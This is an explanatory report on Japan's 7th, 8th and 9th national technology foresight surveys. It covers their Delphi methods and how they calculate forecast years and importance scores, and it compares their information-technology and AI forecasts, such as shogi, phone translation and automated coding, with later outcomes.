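# Japan's 7th, 8th and 9th national technology foresight surveys (2001–2010) and their forecasts for information technology and AI

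## How the three surveys worked and how they produced a forecast year

Japan's technology foresight surveys are large polls of experts about the future of science and technology. The government has run one about every five years since 1971. Each survey gives several thousand researchers and engineers a long list of possible developments and asks when they expect each one to happen. The developments range from cancer drugs to bases on the moon, and information technology is one of a dozen or more subjects. The 7th survey came out in 2001, the 8th in 2005 and the 9th in 2010.

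The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute under Japan's science ministry, published all three surveys. NISTEP says it has run the series since the 5th survey, in 1992. It shared much of the work on the 7th and 8th surveys with a research body, the Institute for Future Technology (未来工学研究所).

All three surveys used the Delphi method, a technique from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. The organizers give the same people the same questionnaire at least twice, and show them the group's first-round answers before the second round. Some people then move towards the majority view, so the answers converge. NISTEP regards the method as a good way to look decades ahead, where forecasters must rely partly on intuition.

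Since 1996 Japan has planned its research spending in five-year Science and Technology Basic Plans. Atsushi Ogasawara, director of NISTEP's foresight centre, wrote in a 2015 article for the Japan Economic Foundation's magazine that the main purpose of the survey series was to inform these plans and the strategies of individual ministries. NISTEP's *Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2005), the report on the Delphi part of the 8th survey, states that the aim was to help set priorities for the Third Basic Plan (2006–2010). NISTEP's *The Seventh Technology Foresight* (2001) has the looser aim of contributing to science policy and giving companies a reference point for their own technology strategies. It appeared in July 2001, after the Second Basic Plan (2001–2005) had started, so the finished report can hardly have shaped that plan, though early results may have. The 9th survey's report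 came out in March 2010, the year before the Fourth Basic Plan (2011–2015) began, and judging by timing alone, it would have served that plan.

### The three rounds side by side

The figures below come from 未来工学研究所's summary of the 7th survey (*文部科学省第７回技術予測調査*, 2012), the 8th survey's report, and NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010).

| | 7th survey | 8th survey | 9th survey |
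|---|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2001 | May 2005 | March 2010 |
| First questionnaire | August 2000 | September–October 2004 | November 2009 |
| Years covered | 2001–2030 | 2006–2035 | to 2040 |
| Topics | 1,065 | 858 | 832 |
| Grouping | 16 fields | 13 fields, 130 areas | 12 numbered panels, 94 areas |
| Final respondents | 3,106 | 2,239 | about 2,900 |
| Information-technology group | 96 topics, 227 final respondents | 75 topics, 144 final respondents | 76 topics (Panel 2) |

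The institute's summary puts the number of forms sent out in the 7th survey at 4,632, while the 8th survey's later report puts it at 4,448. The higher number is probably right, because the institute's sixteen field totals add up to it exactly and *２１世紀の科学技術の展望とそのあり方* (宇都宮, 小笠原 and 桑原, 2000), a NISTEP paper from the months when the survey was still running, also puts the mailing at about 4,600. The higher number gives a first-round response rate of 82 percent instead of 86. Both sources give 3,106 as the number of people who stayed to the end.

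The information-technology groups were small compared with those totals. In the 8th survey, NISTEP sent the information and communications questionnaire to 265 people and received 168 replies in the first round and 144 in the second. Individual forecasts drew on fewer answers because people skipped topics they knew nothing about. For example, 130 people answered the second-round questions on the field's first topic. Companies employed 47 percent of the field's respondents, compared with 27 percent across all thirteen fields, and universities employed 40 percent, compared with 45 percent. The 9th survey had 2,900 respondents, an average of about 240 per panel.

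### From a topic to a year

All these surveys are made up of topics, each a sentence or phrase describing one future technology or social change. In the 8th survey, more than 170 experts on thirteen subcommittees, one for each field, wrote the topics. They first chose areas, which were clusters of related technologies such as "information security" or "ubiquitous networking", and then picked several topics to represent each one. In principle a topic had to have some chance of coming true by 2035, but the subcommittees could include later ones if they saw a need. When two subcommittees wrote much the same topic, both kept it.

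Ikoma Toshiaki, who chaired the steering committee, warned readers that the subcommittees had picked topics for their potential and the high expectations around them, and had not tried to catalogue technology systematically. The choice of topics can shift the average forecast date for a whole field. According to the 8th survey's information subcommittee, the 7th survey had mostly covered information topics whose principles were already understood, so few of them lay far in the future. Some readers took this to mean that the field would run out of new developments in 10 to 20 years. For the 8th survey, the subcommittee deliberately added topics whose principles nobody yet understood. A later average date in 2005 than in 2001 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the experts had become more pessimistic about computing.

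The subcommittee members then recommended respondents who were either researchers with expert knowledge of the field or people supervising such research. They tried to match each field's mix of industry, academia and government, and to bring in more women and more people in their thirties and forties. But only 5 percent of the final respondents were women, and the largest age group was people in their fifties. NISTEP sent the first questionnaire to the candidates who agreed to take part. Respondents were to assume that no world war or economy-destroying catastrophe would happen in the next thirty years.

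For each topic, respondents first rated their own expertise as high, moderate, low or none, and those with none skipped the remaining questions. The others rated the topic's importance to Japan, named the country at the leading edge, and estimated when the topic would be realized by ticking a period rather than writing a year. The periods were 2006–2010, 2011–2015, 2016–2025, 2026–2035, and 2036 or later. Respondents could also tick "will not be realized" or "do not know".

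The second questionnaire went out in December 2004 to the 2,659 people who had returned the first, along with the first-round results. Answers could change considerably between rounds. On the field's first topic, a search system that works out what a person watching a video wants to know, 74 percent of respondents named the United States as the leading country in the first round and 92 percent did in the second. Ten fewer people rated the topic in the second round, but even if all ten had named another country in the first, their absence would have raised the American share only to about 80 percent. Most of the increase must therefore have come from people changing their answers.

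NISTEP ordered the second-round answers for each topic from the earliest date to the latest and took the median as the topic's realization year, which is the year shown in all the timelines. It also marked the first and third quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. NISTEP's reading guide treats a narrow range between them as a sign of strong consensus, but the range may be narrow partly because the Delphi procedure itself pulls answers together.

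An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose 90 people answer on a topic. Ten of them tick "will not be realized" or "do not know", which leaves 80 dates:

| Band | Answers (invented) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 12 | 12 |
| 2011–2015 | 20 | 32 |
| 2016–2025 | 32 | 64 |
| 2026–2035 | 12 | 76 |
| 2036 or later | 4 | 80 |

The halfway point of the 80 answers is the 40th, which falls in the 2016–2025 band. NISTEP's guide gives no formula for placing a year inside a band, but a common convention is to spread the answers evenly across it. The 40th answer is the 8th of the 32 in its band, so it falls a quarter of the way through the ten years, at 2018.5. NISTEP drops decimals from dates, so the realization year would be 2018. The same method puts the quarter mark at 2013 and the three-quarter mark at 2024.

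The median is useful because extreme answers barely affect it. If the four people in the last band had meant the year 3000, the median in this invented example would still be 2018. But the ten people who gave no date don't affect it either, because NISTEP calculated the year only from people who picked a date. It reported refusals and "don't know" answers separately, as percentages. Counting all ten as "later than everyone else" would have moved the median to 2020. A realization year is therefore best read as the middle view of those who expected the development to happen and were willing to say when.

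The bands also limit the precision of any single forecast year. For example, 2017 and 2019 fall in the same ten-year box on the form. The 8th survey's timelines include a topic dated 2038, but the last box on the form was the open-ended "2036 or later", so that date must rest on a further assumption about when the box ends.

### The importance score

NISTEP turned the ratings of importance into a score from 0 to 100:

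importance = (100 × High + 50 × Moderate + 25 × Low + 0 × None) ÷ number of answers

For the video search topic, 14 percent of second-round answers were "high", 73 percent "moderate" and 13 percent "low". The score is 14 + 36.5 + 3.25 = 53.75, which rounds to the published 54. In the first round the split was 32, 54 and 14 percent, which gives 62.5, published as 63. The published score fell nine points between rounds as people moved from "high" to "moderate".

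The steps of this scale are uneven: moving from "none" to "low" adds 25 points, while moving from "moderate" to "high" adds 50. Enthusiastic answers therefore raise the score more than indifferent ones lower it. A topic that every respondent rated "moderate", which the form glossed as "important", would score 50. The average for the information field was 54.3, so the video search topic was about average.

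### Two dates, and two places

Up to and including the 7th survey, each topic had one date. Three NISTEP researchers, 横田, 横尾 and 桑原 (2005), explained in *科学技術の中長期的発展に係る俯瞰的予測調査* that the wording of a topic fixed one of four stages (elucidating a principle, developing the technology, putting it to practical use, or seeing it spread), and respondents dated only that stage. The date therefore gave no indication of how long the remaining stages would take.

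In the 8th survey, NISTEP removed the stage of development from the wording of topics and asked for two dates instead. Technological realization is the point at which the technology can do what the topic describes. Social realization, which the 8th survey calls "social application", is the point at which people can use it in products and services. The 7th survey's topic "practical application of effective measures to prevent cancer metastasis" became "effective technology to prevent cancer metastasis", with a date for each stage. Topics that described social changes, such as most companies going paperless, had only a social realization date.

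This makes it hard to compare a forecast year from the 2001 survey with one from the 2005 survey. In the 8th survey's information field, the two dates were 7.1 years apart on average, with area averages ranging from 4.5 years for very large scale information processing to 8.8 for new principles of communication. A 7th-survey year for "practical use" might correspond to either date or to something in between, and a wrong match can put the comparison off by most of a decade. Several information topics in the 8th survey also kept the old opening "Widespread use of", and it is hard to say what technological realization means for a topic about spread.

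The 9th survey kept the 8th's two dates but changed where the second one applied. In the 8th, unless otherwise stated in the topic, both dates referred to whichever country or region would get there first. In the 9th, NISTEP asked when the technology would exist somewhere in the world and when it would come into use in Japan. If a hypothetical product went on sale in the United States in 2020 and in Japan in 2025, the correct social date would be 2020 under the 8th survey's rule and 2025 under the 9th's. If the 9th survey has a later social date than the 8th for a similar topic, the experts may have become less optimistic, or they may only have expected Japan to lag. For the same reason, the gap between the two dates in the 9th survey combines the time from laboratory to product with the time a product takes to reach Japan.

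The 9th survey also used different date bands: 2011–2015, 2016–2020, 2021–2030, 2031–2040, and 2041 or later. The ten-year bands therefore began in 2021 instead of 2016.

### What the 8th survey added to the questionnaire

The 7th survey was already meant to cover what society wanted as well as what engineers thought possible. Besides its fourteen technology subcommittees, it had three on needs: new social and economic systems, the falling birth rate and ageing, and safety. Ogasawara concluded in the article for JEF that the needs were so varied that nobody could tell which ones would matter, and that a British foresight programme of about the same time had the same problem.

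For the 8th survey, NISTEP therefore added three studies to the Delphi questionnaire. The Institute for Future Technology (未来工学研究所) carried out the Delphi survey and two of the added studies, according to its *科学技術の中長期発展に係る俯瞰的予測調査* (2012). NISTEP's *Comprehensive Analysis of Science and Technology Benchmarking and Foresight* (2005) describes the methods.

The study of social and economic needs started from the 7th survey's list and added needs from government white papers, industry literature and interviews. The researchers grouped the list by cluster analysis, using a web survey of 4,000 people, and weighted the groups with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a technique that derives weights from comparisons of two items at a time. Separate panels of intellectuals, members of the public and business executives then discussed what kind of society they wanted in 10 to 30 years. Finally, 109 experts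 estimated how far science and technology could help with each need. NISTEP called this last step a trial and said no established method existed for linking needs to particular technologies.

The study of rapidly developing research areas involved no opinion polling. It worked from citations, on the principle that two papers probably deal with related matters if later papers often cite them together. The steps were these:

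1. Take the most-cited 1 percent of papers in each of 22 fields for each year from 1997 to 2002, about 45,000 papers.
2. Group papers that others often cite together. For this NISTEP used 5,221 ready-made "research fronts", containing about 20,000 of the papers, from a commercial database, Thomson Scientific's Essential Science Indicators.
3. Group the fronts in the same way, this time across field boundaries. This gave 679 research areas.
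4. Mark the fronts whose citations were growing fast (there were 984), and keep every area that contained more than one of them.

That left 153 rapidly developing areas, 51 of which had four or more fast-growing fronts. The method identifies basic science that is already attracting attention, so it complements a questionnaire about applications, but it cannot forecast when anything will happen.

A study in the same volume found that, compared with other countries, Japan published a high proportion of its papers in chemistry, materials science and physics and a low proportion in computer science and mathematics. Rating their own field, the Delphi respondents put Japan behind the United States in all nine information areas, scoring it below 5 on a ten-point scale where 5 meant the two countries were level.

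The scenarios relied on individual judgement, so they could include unusual opinions that the Delphi survey's medians would obscure. A subcommittee chose 48 themes in basic science, technology and social change. Academic societies and business groups recommended and voted on people whose vision of the future seemed worth hearing, and the subcommittee chose two suitable writers for each theme. Each scenario had to analyse the past and present, describe how the theme would develop, and set out the action Japan should take. NISTEP had never tried this before and admitted to a good deal of trial and error.

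### How the 9th survey reorganized the questions

For the 9th survey, NISTEP began with problems and worked back to technologies. It set four "grand challenges" for Japan: a central role in world science, sustainable growth through green innovation, a successful model of healthy ageing, and a secure life. Four preliminary panels, on security, safety, international collaboration and international competitiveness, then drew 24 "critical issues" from the discussion of goals.

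After that, twelve panels with 135 members from the natural sciences, social sciences and humanities wrote the topics. They collected keywords, grouped them into areas and defined topics for each area, giving preference to technologies that could help with global or national problems. The panels had numbers instead of names because NISTEP did not want the old disciplines to limit the discussion. Panel 2 described its viewpoint as information technology "including media and contents". Panel 1 covered electronics and communications, so Panel 2 did not contain all of the 9th survey's topics on computing and communications.

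Two other exercises ran alongside the questionnaire. The first produced new scenarios by several methods. Expert groups discussed paths towards the goals, younger people imagined future services, and NISTEP used the Delphi results to depict daily life in 2025. The second was a series of regional workshops and a wrap-up session on what Japan's regions could contribute to green innovation.

Ogasawara described a drawback of starting from problems in the piece for JEF, while the 10th survey was under way. A survey built around society's problems may include too little cutting-edge science, though one built around promising technologies can neglect what they are for. The 9th survey's list of information technology topics therefore leans towards uses with an evident public benefit, and a topic's absence from it is weak evidence that the experts did not foresee the technology.

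## Forecasts for machine intelligence, speech and translation

Neither the 8th survey nor the 9th had a field for artificial intelligence. In the 8th, the topics that would now be considered AI forecasts were spread across information areas such as "human support" and "high-productivity computing". In the 9th, most such topics were in Panel 2, where 209 people answered the second questionnaire.

The 8th survey's information subcommittee thought that the label "artificial intelligence" caused trouble. Saito Tadao, who signed its overview, compared it to the phrase "machine that flies like a bird", used before airplanes existed. People describe a device that doesn't exist yet in terms of something familiar, in this case the brain. According to Saito, some experts took AI topics to mean building something that resembles a brain, while others took them to mean any advanced information processing,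 so their forecast dates tended to split into two groups. The median can then fall in a period that few people in either group chose.

The long-range topics that the subcommittee added after the 7th survey made up only a small part of the 8th survey's list. Of the 68 information topics with a forecast date for technological realization, 50 were expected by 2015 and only seven after 2020. Four of those seven were about the brain or human thought, two about exotic forms of communication and one about quantum computing. Except for machine creativity, every forecast for an AI ability was for 2019 or earlier.

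The table covers only the 8th and 9th surveys. "On time" means within two years of the forecast. The 9th survey's social dates are for Japan.

| Survey | Topic, in brief | Technological realization | Social realization | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8th | Answering questions from the whole Web, with summaries | 2010 | 2014 | Late (about 2023) |
| 8th | Electronic secretary in wide use | 2011 | 2016 | On time (2011) |
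| 8th | Identifying people by face and voice, 99.9% accurate | 2012 | 2018 | Technology late; close by 2018 for faces |
| 8th | Synthetic speech equal to a human voice | 2013 | 2019 | Technology late (2017), products on time (2018) |
| 8th | Recognizing diverse objects, 99.9% accurate | 2014 | 2021 | Too vague to judge |
| 8th | Turning scattered facts into a readable presentation | 2014 | 2021 | Technology late, products on time (2023) |
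| 8th | Building applications automatically from components | 2014 | 2021 | Late (about 2024) |
| 8th | Beating a professional shogi champion | 2017 | 2024 | On time (2017), social use early |
| 8th | Translating telephone in wide use | 2017 | 2025 | On time, depending on "wide use" |
| 8th | Half the work of a judge, lawyer or patent agent | 2018 | 2028 | Technology late; "half" too vague to date |
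| 8th | Useful new ideas from machines in many fields | 2025 | none given | On time in part |
| 9th | Lifelike computer-made films that individuals can afford | 2019 | 2027 | Technology late; short clips since about 2025 |
| 9th | Machine translation that learns cultural background | 2020 | 2029 | Technology late, use early (about 2023) |
| 9th | Film scripts made from the images | 2020 | 2030 | Technology late, use early (about 2024) |
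| 9th | Halving human work on very large software | 2022 | 2031 | Technology late; depends on the measure |

### Shogi

In shogi, or Japanese chess, players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, so the game doesn't simplify towards the end as chess does, and programs took longer to master it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but shogi programs were still much weaker than the best professionals when NISTEP sent out the 8th survey's questionnaire in 2004.

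In the second round, 83 percent of respondents gave "software capable of beating a professional shogi champion" low importance as a national goal. Its importance score was 26, less than half the field's average. Only two of the 86 people who answered rated their own expertise as high, but their forecast of 2017 was correct. In April and May of that year, the program Ponanza won both games of a match against Satō Amahiko, who held the Meijin title, the oldest in professional shogi.

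This was partly luck, because respondents had only ticked a box for 2016 to 2025 and the exact year came from the calculation. The forecast's accuracy also depended on the word "champion". Ponanza had already beaten a lower-ranked professional, Satō Shin'ichi, in March 2013, so the forecast would have been four years too late if the topic had said "a professional player".

The social date of 2024 was much too late. In May 2017 a free program called elmo beat Ponanza at the World Computer Shogi Championship, so anyone with a home computer could soon have an opponent stronger than the Meijin. It's unclear what respondents thought would take another seven years. They may have just added their usual gap, since the two dates were almost exactly seven years apart on average across the information field.

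*AI時代の自動翻訳技術* (2018), an article from oil company ENEOS's research arm about machine translation, lists the defeats of top shogi and go players among the events that set off an AI boom.

### The translating telephone

One topic in the 8th survey was "widespread use of a telephone with real-time language translation capability". Respondents gave it an importance score of 63, above the field's average. In the second round, 74 percent named Japan as the leading country, up from 54 percent in the first. For most other topics in the area, about nine in ten named the United States.

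Researchers in Japan had worked on speech translation since the late 1980s, largely at ATR, a telecommunications institute in Kyoto. An ATR project plan written shortly before the 21st century cites surveys that forecast practical translation of careful speech around 2010 and of natural speech, in real time, in 2020. The first date was about right. In July 2010 the government institute that had taken over ATR's research released VoiceTra, an iPhone app that translated spoken travel phrases. An undated Cabinet Office (内閣府) slide, probably from about the same time, also describes travel-level translation between Japanese, English and Chinese on a mobile device as an achievement, and forecasts natural translation in many situations within five to ten years.

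In November 2012, NTT Docomo, Japan's largest mobile operator, launched a mass-market service that translated phone calls between Japanese and English, Chinese or Korean. It seems to have been the first of its kind. Microsoft released a preview of translation for Skype calls in December 2014. If a working service counts as technological realization, the forecast date of 2017 was about five years too late.

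The quality was poor, though. According to ENEOS, translation between Japanese and English lagged far behind translation between easier pairs such as Japanese and Korean. People mocked its mistakes, and it was not widely used until accuracy rose sharply with the revival of AI after 2010. Google moved its Japanese translation to neural networks in November 2016. The forecast of 2017 looks good if it is judged by when translation became useful, rather than by when a service existed.

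Phone makers then made call translation a standard feature. Samsung built it into the Galaxy S24 in January 2024, with Japanese among the languages, and Apple added it to the iPhone in September 2025. The respondents were therefore right about 2025 as well if "widespread use" means that very many phones can translate a call. The forecast is harder to check if the phrase means that many people regularly hold translated calls, because people who own such a phone may not use the feature.

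Five years later, the 9th survey's respondents were no more optimistic. They expected simultaneous translation technology that draws on a multilingual collection of text from the world's websites to be developed in 2020 and used in Japan in 2028. They gave almost the same dates, 2020 and 2029, for a system that learns cultural background and proper names by itself. Large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text from the Web, fit both descriptions rather well. By 2023 they were translating and taking context into account fairly well, about three years after the forecast dates for the technology and about six years before those for its use in Japan.

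### Assistants, voices and images

The clearest successful forecast outside shogi was for the "electronic secretary", a terminal with speech recognition, fuzzy search, schedule management and access to databases. The forecast dates were 2011 for the technology and 2016 for its use. Apple released Siri in October 2011 and a Japanese version in March 2012, when Docomo also launched a spoken assistant. By 2016 such assistants came with almost every smartphone.

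Respondents were far too optimistic about systems that answer questions from the Web. In 2005 they were asked about a system that would let people use the Web "like an encyclopedia", with summaries and a way to ask questions. They expected the technology in 2010 and products in 2014, one of the shortest gaps between technology and use of any topic. Google began showing boxes of facts beside its search results in 2012, which covers part of this. But a system that reads several pages and writes a summary in answer to an ordinary question reached the public only around the start of 2023, when Microsoft and others connected language models to web search.

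The second date forecast for a related topic was more accurate. The topic was a system that turns scattered facts into an easily understood story and shows it as a presentation, adding figures and images on request. Respondents expected the research to succeed in 2014 and a product to follow in 2021. In November 2023, Microsoft began selling an assistant that drafts PowerPoint presentations from a company's documents. The research succeeded about nine years later than expected, but companies needed only months to turn it into a product, rather than the seven years respondents had allowed, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

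The same thing happened with synthetic speech, to a smaller degree. Speech "with quality identical to human voice" was forecast for technological realization in 2013 and social realization in 2019. In *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (2017), Shen, Pang, Weiss and colleagues at Google reported that listeners rated their system 4.53 out of 5, against 4.58 for professional recordings. Google began selling voices based on related technology in March 2018. The technological date was therefore four years too early and the social date one year too late.

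The two recognition forecasts are hard to check despite their exact threshold of 99.9 percent. For identifying people by face and voice, respondents gave 2012 and 2018. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in November 2018 that the best face recognition program failed to find the right person in 0.2 percent of searches among 26.6 million photographs, down from 4 percent in 2014. So face recognition alone had come close to the target by 2018, the social date, at least with good photographs. Respondents to the 9th survey gave 2015 and 2022 for picking out one person's face in a crowd, for example to find a runaway, which is harder than matching the posed pictures in official databases.

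The other threshold, for recognizing "diverse objects, such as buildings, humans, and cars", is close to meaningless without a fixed set of images. ImageNet is the best-known test of this ability, but Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6 percent of the labels in its validation set were wrong, so a perfect system would score well under 99.9 percent on it. Object recognition has been good enough for a very wide range of products since the late 2010s, but nobody can say in which year it passed the threshold.

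The 9th survey's respondents forecast technology that could watch an old film and write out its script, including the actors' directions and descriptions of the scenery and props. They expected the technology to exist in 2020 and to be in use in Japan in 2030. In February 2024, Google demonstrated Gemini 1.5 Pro following the plot of a 44-minute silent film and picking out small details. Producing a script is a short step from there, so the forecast was about four years too early for the technology and several years too late for its use in Japan.

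They also expected ordinary people to be able to make computer-animated films "indistinguishable from live-action movies" at an affordable price. They forecast that the technology would be ready in 2019 and in use in Japan in 2027, which is still a year away. Since about 2025, cheap video generators have produced short clips, with speech, that can pass for camera footage. A whole film is harder, because the virtual actors have to stay consistent and convincing for an hour or more.

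### Writing software

Forecasts about automating software development predate the 8th survey. The research institute 未来工学研究所 quotes a topic from one of the surveys published between 1992 and 2001, in which better verification makes it possible to develop large, error-free software quickly. The 8th survey had several similar topics, and respondents gave three of them a technological date of 2014: building an application automatically from existing components, correcting logical inconsistencies in large programs, and software that repairs itself when hardware fails. The social dates were 2021 for the first and 2023 for the other two.

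No tool available in 2014 could build a useful application from a general description. GitHub's Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool, went on general sale in June 2022, and it mostly completed lines and functions for programmers as they wrote code. Tools that turn a plain description into a small working application became common in late 2024. The forecast was therefore ten years too early for the technology and about three years too early for its use.

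The 9th survey's version used a more useful measure, describing a tool that would cut the human share of the work on "ultra-large scale software" to half. It gave dates of 2022 and 2031. Whether such a tool exists yet depends on how one measures human participation.

Some companies are well past it, measured by who writes the code. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) reports figures from a securities filing by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But the engineers still direct and review the work, which also counts as participation.

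A fairer measure is the amount of human work per unit of output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. If working hours stayed the same, human work per change fell by half, which is the 9th survey's threshold.

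*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. If working hours stayed the same, 30 percent more releases means about 23 percent less human work per release, which is less than half the reduction in the forecast.

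None of these figures is specifically about "ultra-large scale" software, which other topics in the 9th survey define as more than 100 million lines of code. They also provide little evidence about ordinary Japanese companies, the subject of the 2031 social date. On the evidence from 2026, the technological date was a few years too early, and the social date can still be met, perhaps years early.

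### Professional work and creativity

The 8th survey also included a topic on expert systems that could do about half the work of judges, lawyers, patent agents and similar professionals. Expert systems, the dominant approach to AI in the 1980s, are programs that apply rules written by human specialists. Respondents expected the technology to be developed in 2018 and put into use in 2028, a ten-year gap that was one of the longest in the field.

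Between the first and second rounds, the share of respondents who said the technology would never exist fell from 5 percent to zero, and the share who didn't know fell from 8 percent to 2 percent. Only four of the 98 people who answered rated their expertise as high. Respondents seem to have expected the law to delay the software's use. Among those who wanted government measures to bring it into use, 60 percent chose relaxing regulations, the most common answer.

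No software could do close to half of a lawyer's work in 2018. The language models of 2026 can search case law, draft contracts and compare patent claims with earlier inventions, without the hand-written rules that the topic implied. "Half" could refer to a lawyer's hours, separate tasks or fees, and each measure would give a different answer. Judges also need legal authority, so a program that drafts a sound ruling still can't issue it. The technological date was too early on any of these readings, but there is no obvious way to say by how many years.

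Respondents forecast that in 2025 researchers would model human creativity and intuition, and machines would produce ideas useful in many fields. They expected every other AI ability on the list to arrive earlier.

Machines began producing useful new ideas at about the forecast time. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to invent and improve algorithms. It found a way to multiply certain small matrices in fewer steps than the best method known since 1969, and a scheduling rule that saves 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. AI later produced new mathematics on a much larger scale. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that the papers, all by an unreleased OpenAI model, solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew the three because of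 a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) adds that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

The part about modelling human creativity has not come true. Psychologists would not accept these systems as models of human creativity, and their makers did not need a theory of intuition to build them. Experts who took the topic to mean advanced information processing could reasonably call the 2025 forecast correct, but not those who took it to mean copying the brain.

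## How the forecasts were later checked and used

NISTEP has checked its old surveys since 1992, when the 5th survey included a review of the topics from 1971. Each later survey added one more old survey to the review. The check made with the 9th survey at the end of 2009 covered the first five surveys (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*).

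### How old topics are graded

The twelve panels that wrote the 9th survey's topics also graded each old topic as fully realized, partly realized or not realized. A topic was partly realized if only some of what it described had happened, or if it had come true from some points of view but not from others. When a topic had failed, the panel also recorded why, choosing among technical difficulty, social obstacles, cost, a rival technology and lack of demand.

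The panels counted a topic as realized if it had happened by the time they met. They did not compare forecast years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when something was realized. For example, the 1st survey forecast a worldwide real-time booking network for transport and hotels for 1980, and Yokoo lists it among the realized topics. It would also have counted as realized if the network had taken until 2005. A high realization rate therefore means that the experts chose developments that did happen, but it gives almost no information about how accurately they predicted the dates.

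The middle grade, "partly realized", can also overstate progress. The 5th survey forecast AI that imitates the brain's thought processes for 2017, and the panel judged that this was already partly realized at the end of 2009, when no program could hold an ordinary conversation. Yokoo lists it among thirteen topics that arrived more than five years early, all of which received only the middle grade.

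### What the assessments found

About 70 percent of the topics from the first five surveys were at least partly realized by the end of 2009. As a survey ages, more of its topics are fully realized, but the unrealized share stays near 30 percent, so topics not realized in the first 20 years mostly remain unrealized. Information technology had a high share of fully realized topics, while transport and energy had low shares. Topics that respondents had rated as unimportant were usually realized less often than others, though several in information technology came true, as the shogi forecast later did.

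Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure. The panels gave this reason for the 5th survey's topic on developing large, error-free software quickly, which respondents had expected by 2009. Rival technologies were a more common reason in information technology, especially communications, than in other fields. The 5th survey had forecast that ISDN, a standard for digital telephone lines, would connect Japan automatically to almost every country by 2004, but other technology took its place. The panels blamed lack of demand for the failure of programming by voice, which the 2nd survey had forecast for 1996. People can now describe a program aloud to an AI tool, so that judgment may need revising.

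The forecast dates for some advances moved later about as fast as time passed. The 2nd survey, in 1977, forecast that by 1993 there would be a way to prevent cancer from spreading. The 5th survey, in 1992, gave 2007 in one field and 2011 in another, and the 9th gave 2023.

Yoda's *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making* reports that an earlier assessment, made with the 8th survey, found rates of 66 to 73 percent for the first four surveys. The assessment covered only 933 of the 4th survey's 1,071 topics. If the other 138 had all failed, the 4th survey's rate would drop from 66 to about 57 percent.

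The Institute for Future Technology's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* compared the surveys' realization rates about 20 years after each one. The table's last two columns show the share of topics that concerned a technology coming into widespread use and the share that respondents had expected to be realized in the near term.

| Survey | Judged in | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized | Widespread use | Near term |
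|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 19% | 24% |
| 2nd | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 25% | 32% |
| 3rd | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 31% | 27% |
| 4th | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 26% | 13% |
| 5th | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 27% | 2% |

The fully realized share fell by almost two-thirds, but the combined rate was slightly higher for the 5th survey (68 percent) than for the 1st (64 percent). The institute attributes this to later surveys having more topics about widespread use. Whether a technology spreads depends on society as well as engineering and is hard to judge, so panels tended to choose the middle grade. Based on the institute's figures, a sharp drop in near-term forecasts may also have contributed, since Yokoo found that topics with early dates were the most likely to be realized.

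The drop from 28 to 20 percent between the 1st and 3rd surveys may be due to topics about widespread use, whose share rose by 12 percentage points. Near-term forecasts can't explain this drop because they became slightly more common. After the 3rd survey, a decline in near-term forecasts may explain the further fall, but topics about widespread use can't. The judges also changed between assessments and may have become stricter. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the experts were getting worse at forecasting.

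The most recent assessment is the *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), which the Institute for Future Technology carried out for NISTEP. It covered 1,596 topics: all 1,065 from the 7th survey, 384 that appeared only in the 6th, and 147 from the 5th that the panels had graded as not realized in 2009. The researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news articles. When that evidence was inconclusive, they sent an online questionnaire to NISTEP's network of experts. People with experience of earlier surveys then reviewed the grades in meetings and interviews.

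The result was again about 70 percent, but it is hard to compare with earlier rates because it includes the 147 old failures. Depending on how many of those had come true since 2009, the rate for the other topics could be between 67 and 77 percent.

The institute's summary gives no separate rate for the 7th survey or for information technology. A web search in late 2026 found no full report, and no assessment of the 8th or 9th survey. The institute chose surveys that were about 20 years old. The 8th reached that age only in 2025, and the 9th will reach it in 2030.

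A rate for the 7th survey's information field would include very little that the survey itself called AI. In 2025, NISTEP researchers Kishimoto and Tomizawa searched all the surveys for the term. They found five topics in the 7th survey, one in the 8th, none in the 9th and 44 in the 12th. Only one of the 7th survey's five topics was in electronics and information. It described an "AI chip" that could understand emotions, which was also the one topic found in the 8th survey. The search missed topics that describe AI without naming it, such as the translating telephone.

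### What weakens the dates

Most people who forecast a date for a topic were not specialists in it. Of the 130 people who answered on the first topic in the 8th survey's information field, 14 rated their expertise as high. This seems to have been typical. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) reports that 10 to 20 percent of respondents in the 2014 survey had high expertise and about 60 percent had low expertise, and that the 9th survey's figures differed by only about five points. In the 9th survey, each person answered 40 to 70 percent of the topics in a field, too many to know them all well.

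Relying only on specialists would create a different problem, because they may favour their own field. Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, notes that experts take part partly to win budgets and public support for their own subjects, though also out of idealism. NISTEP tested for this bias with a second questionnaire in the 8th survey. It also warned readers that the results were opinion and not "the truth".

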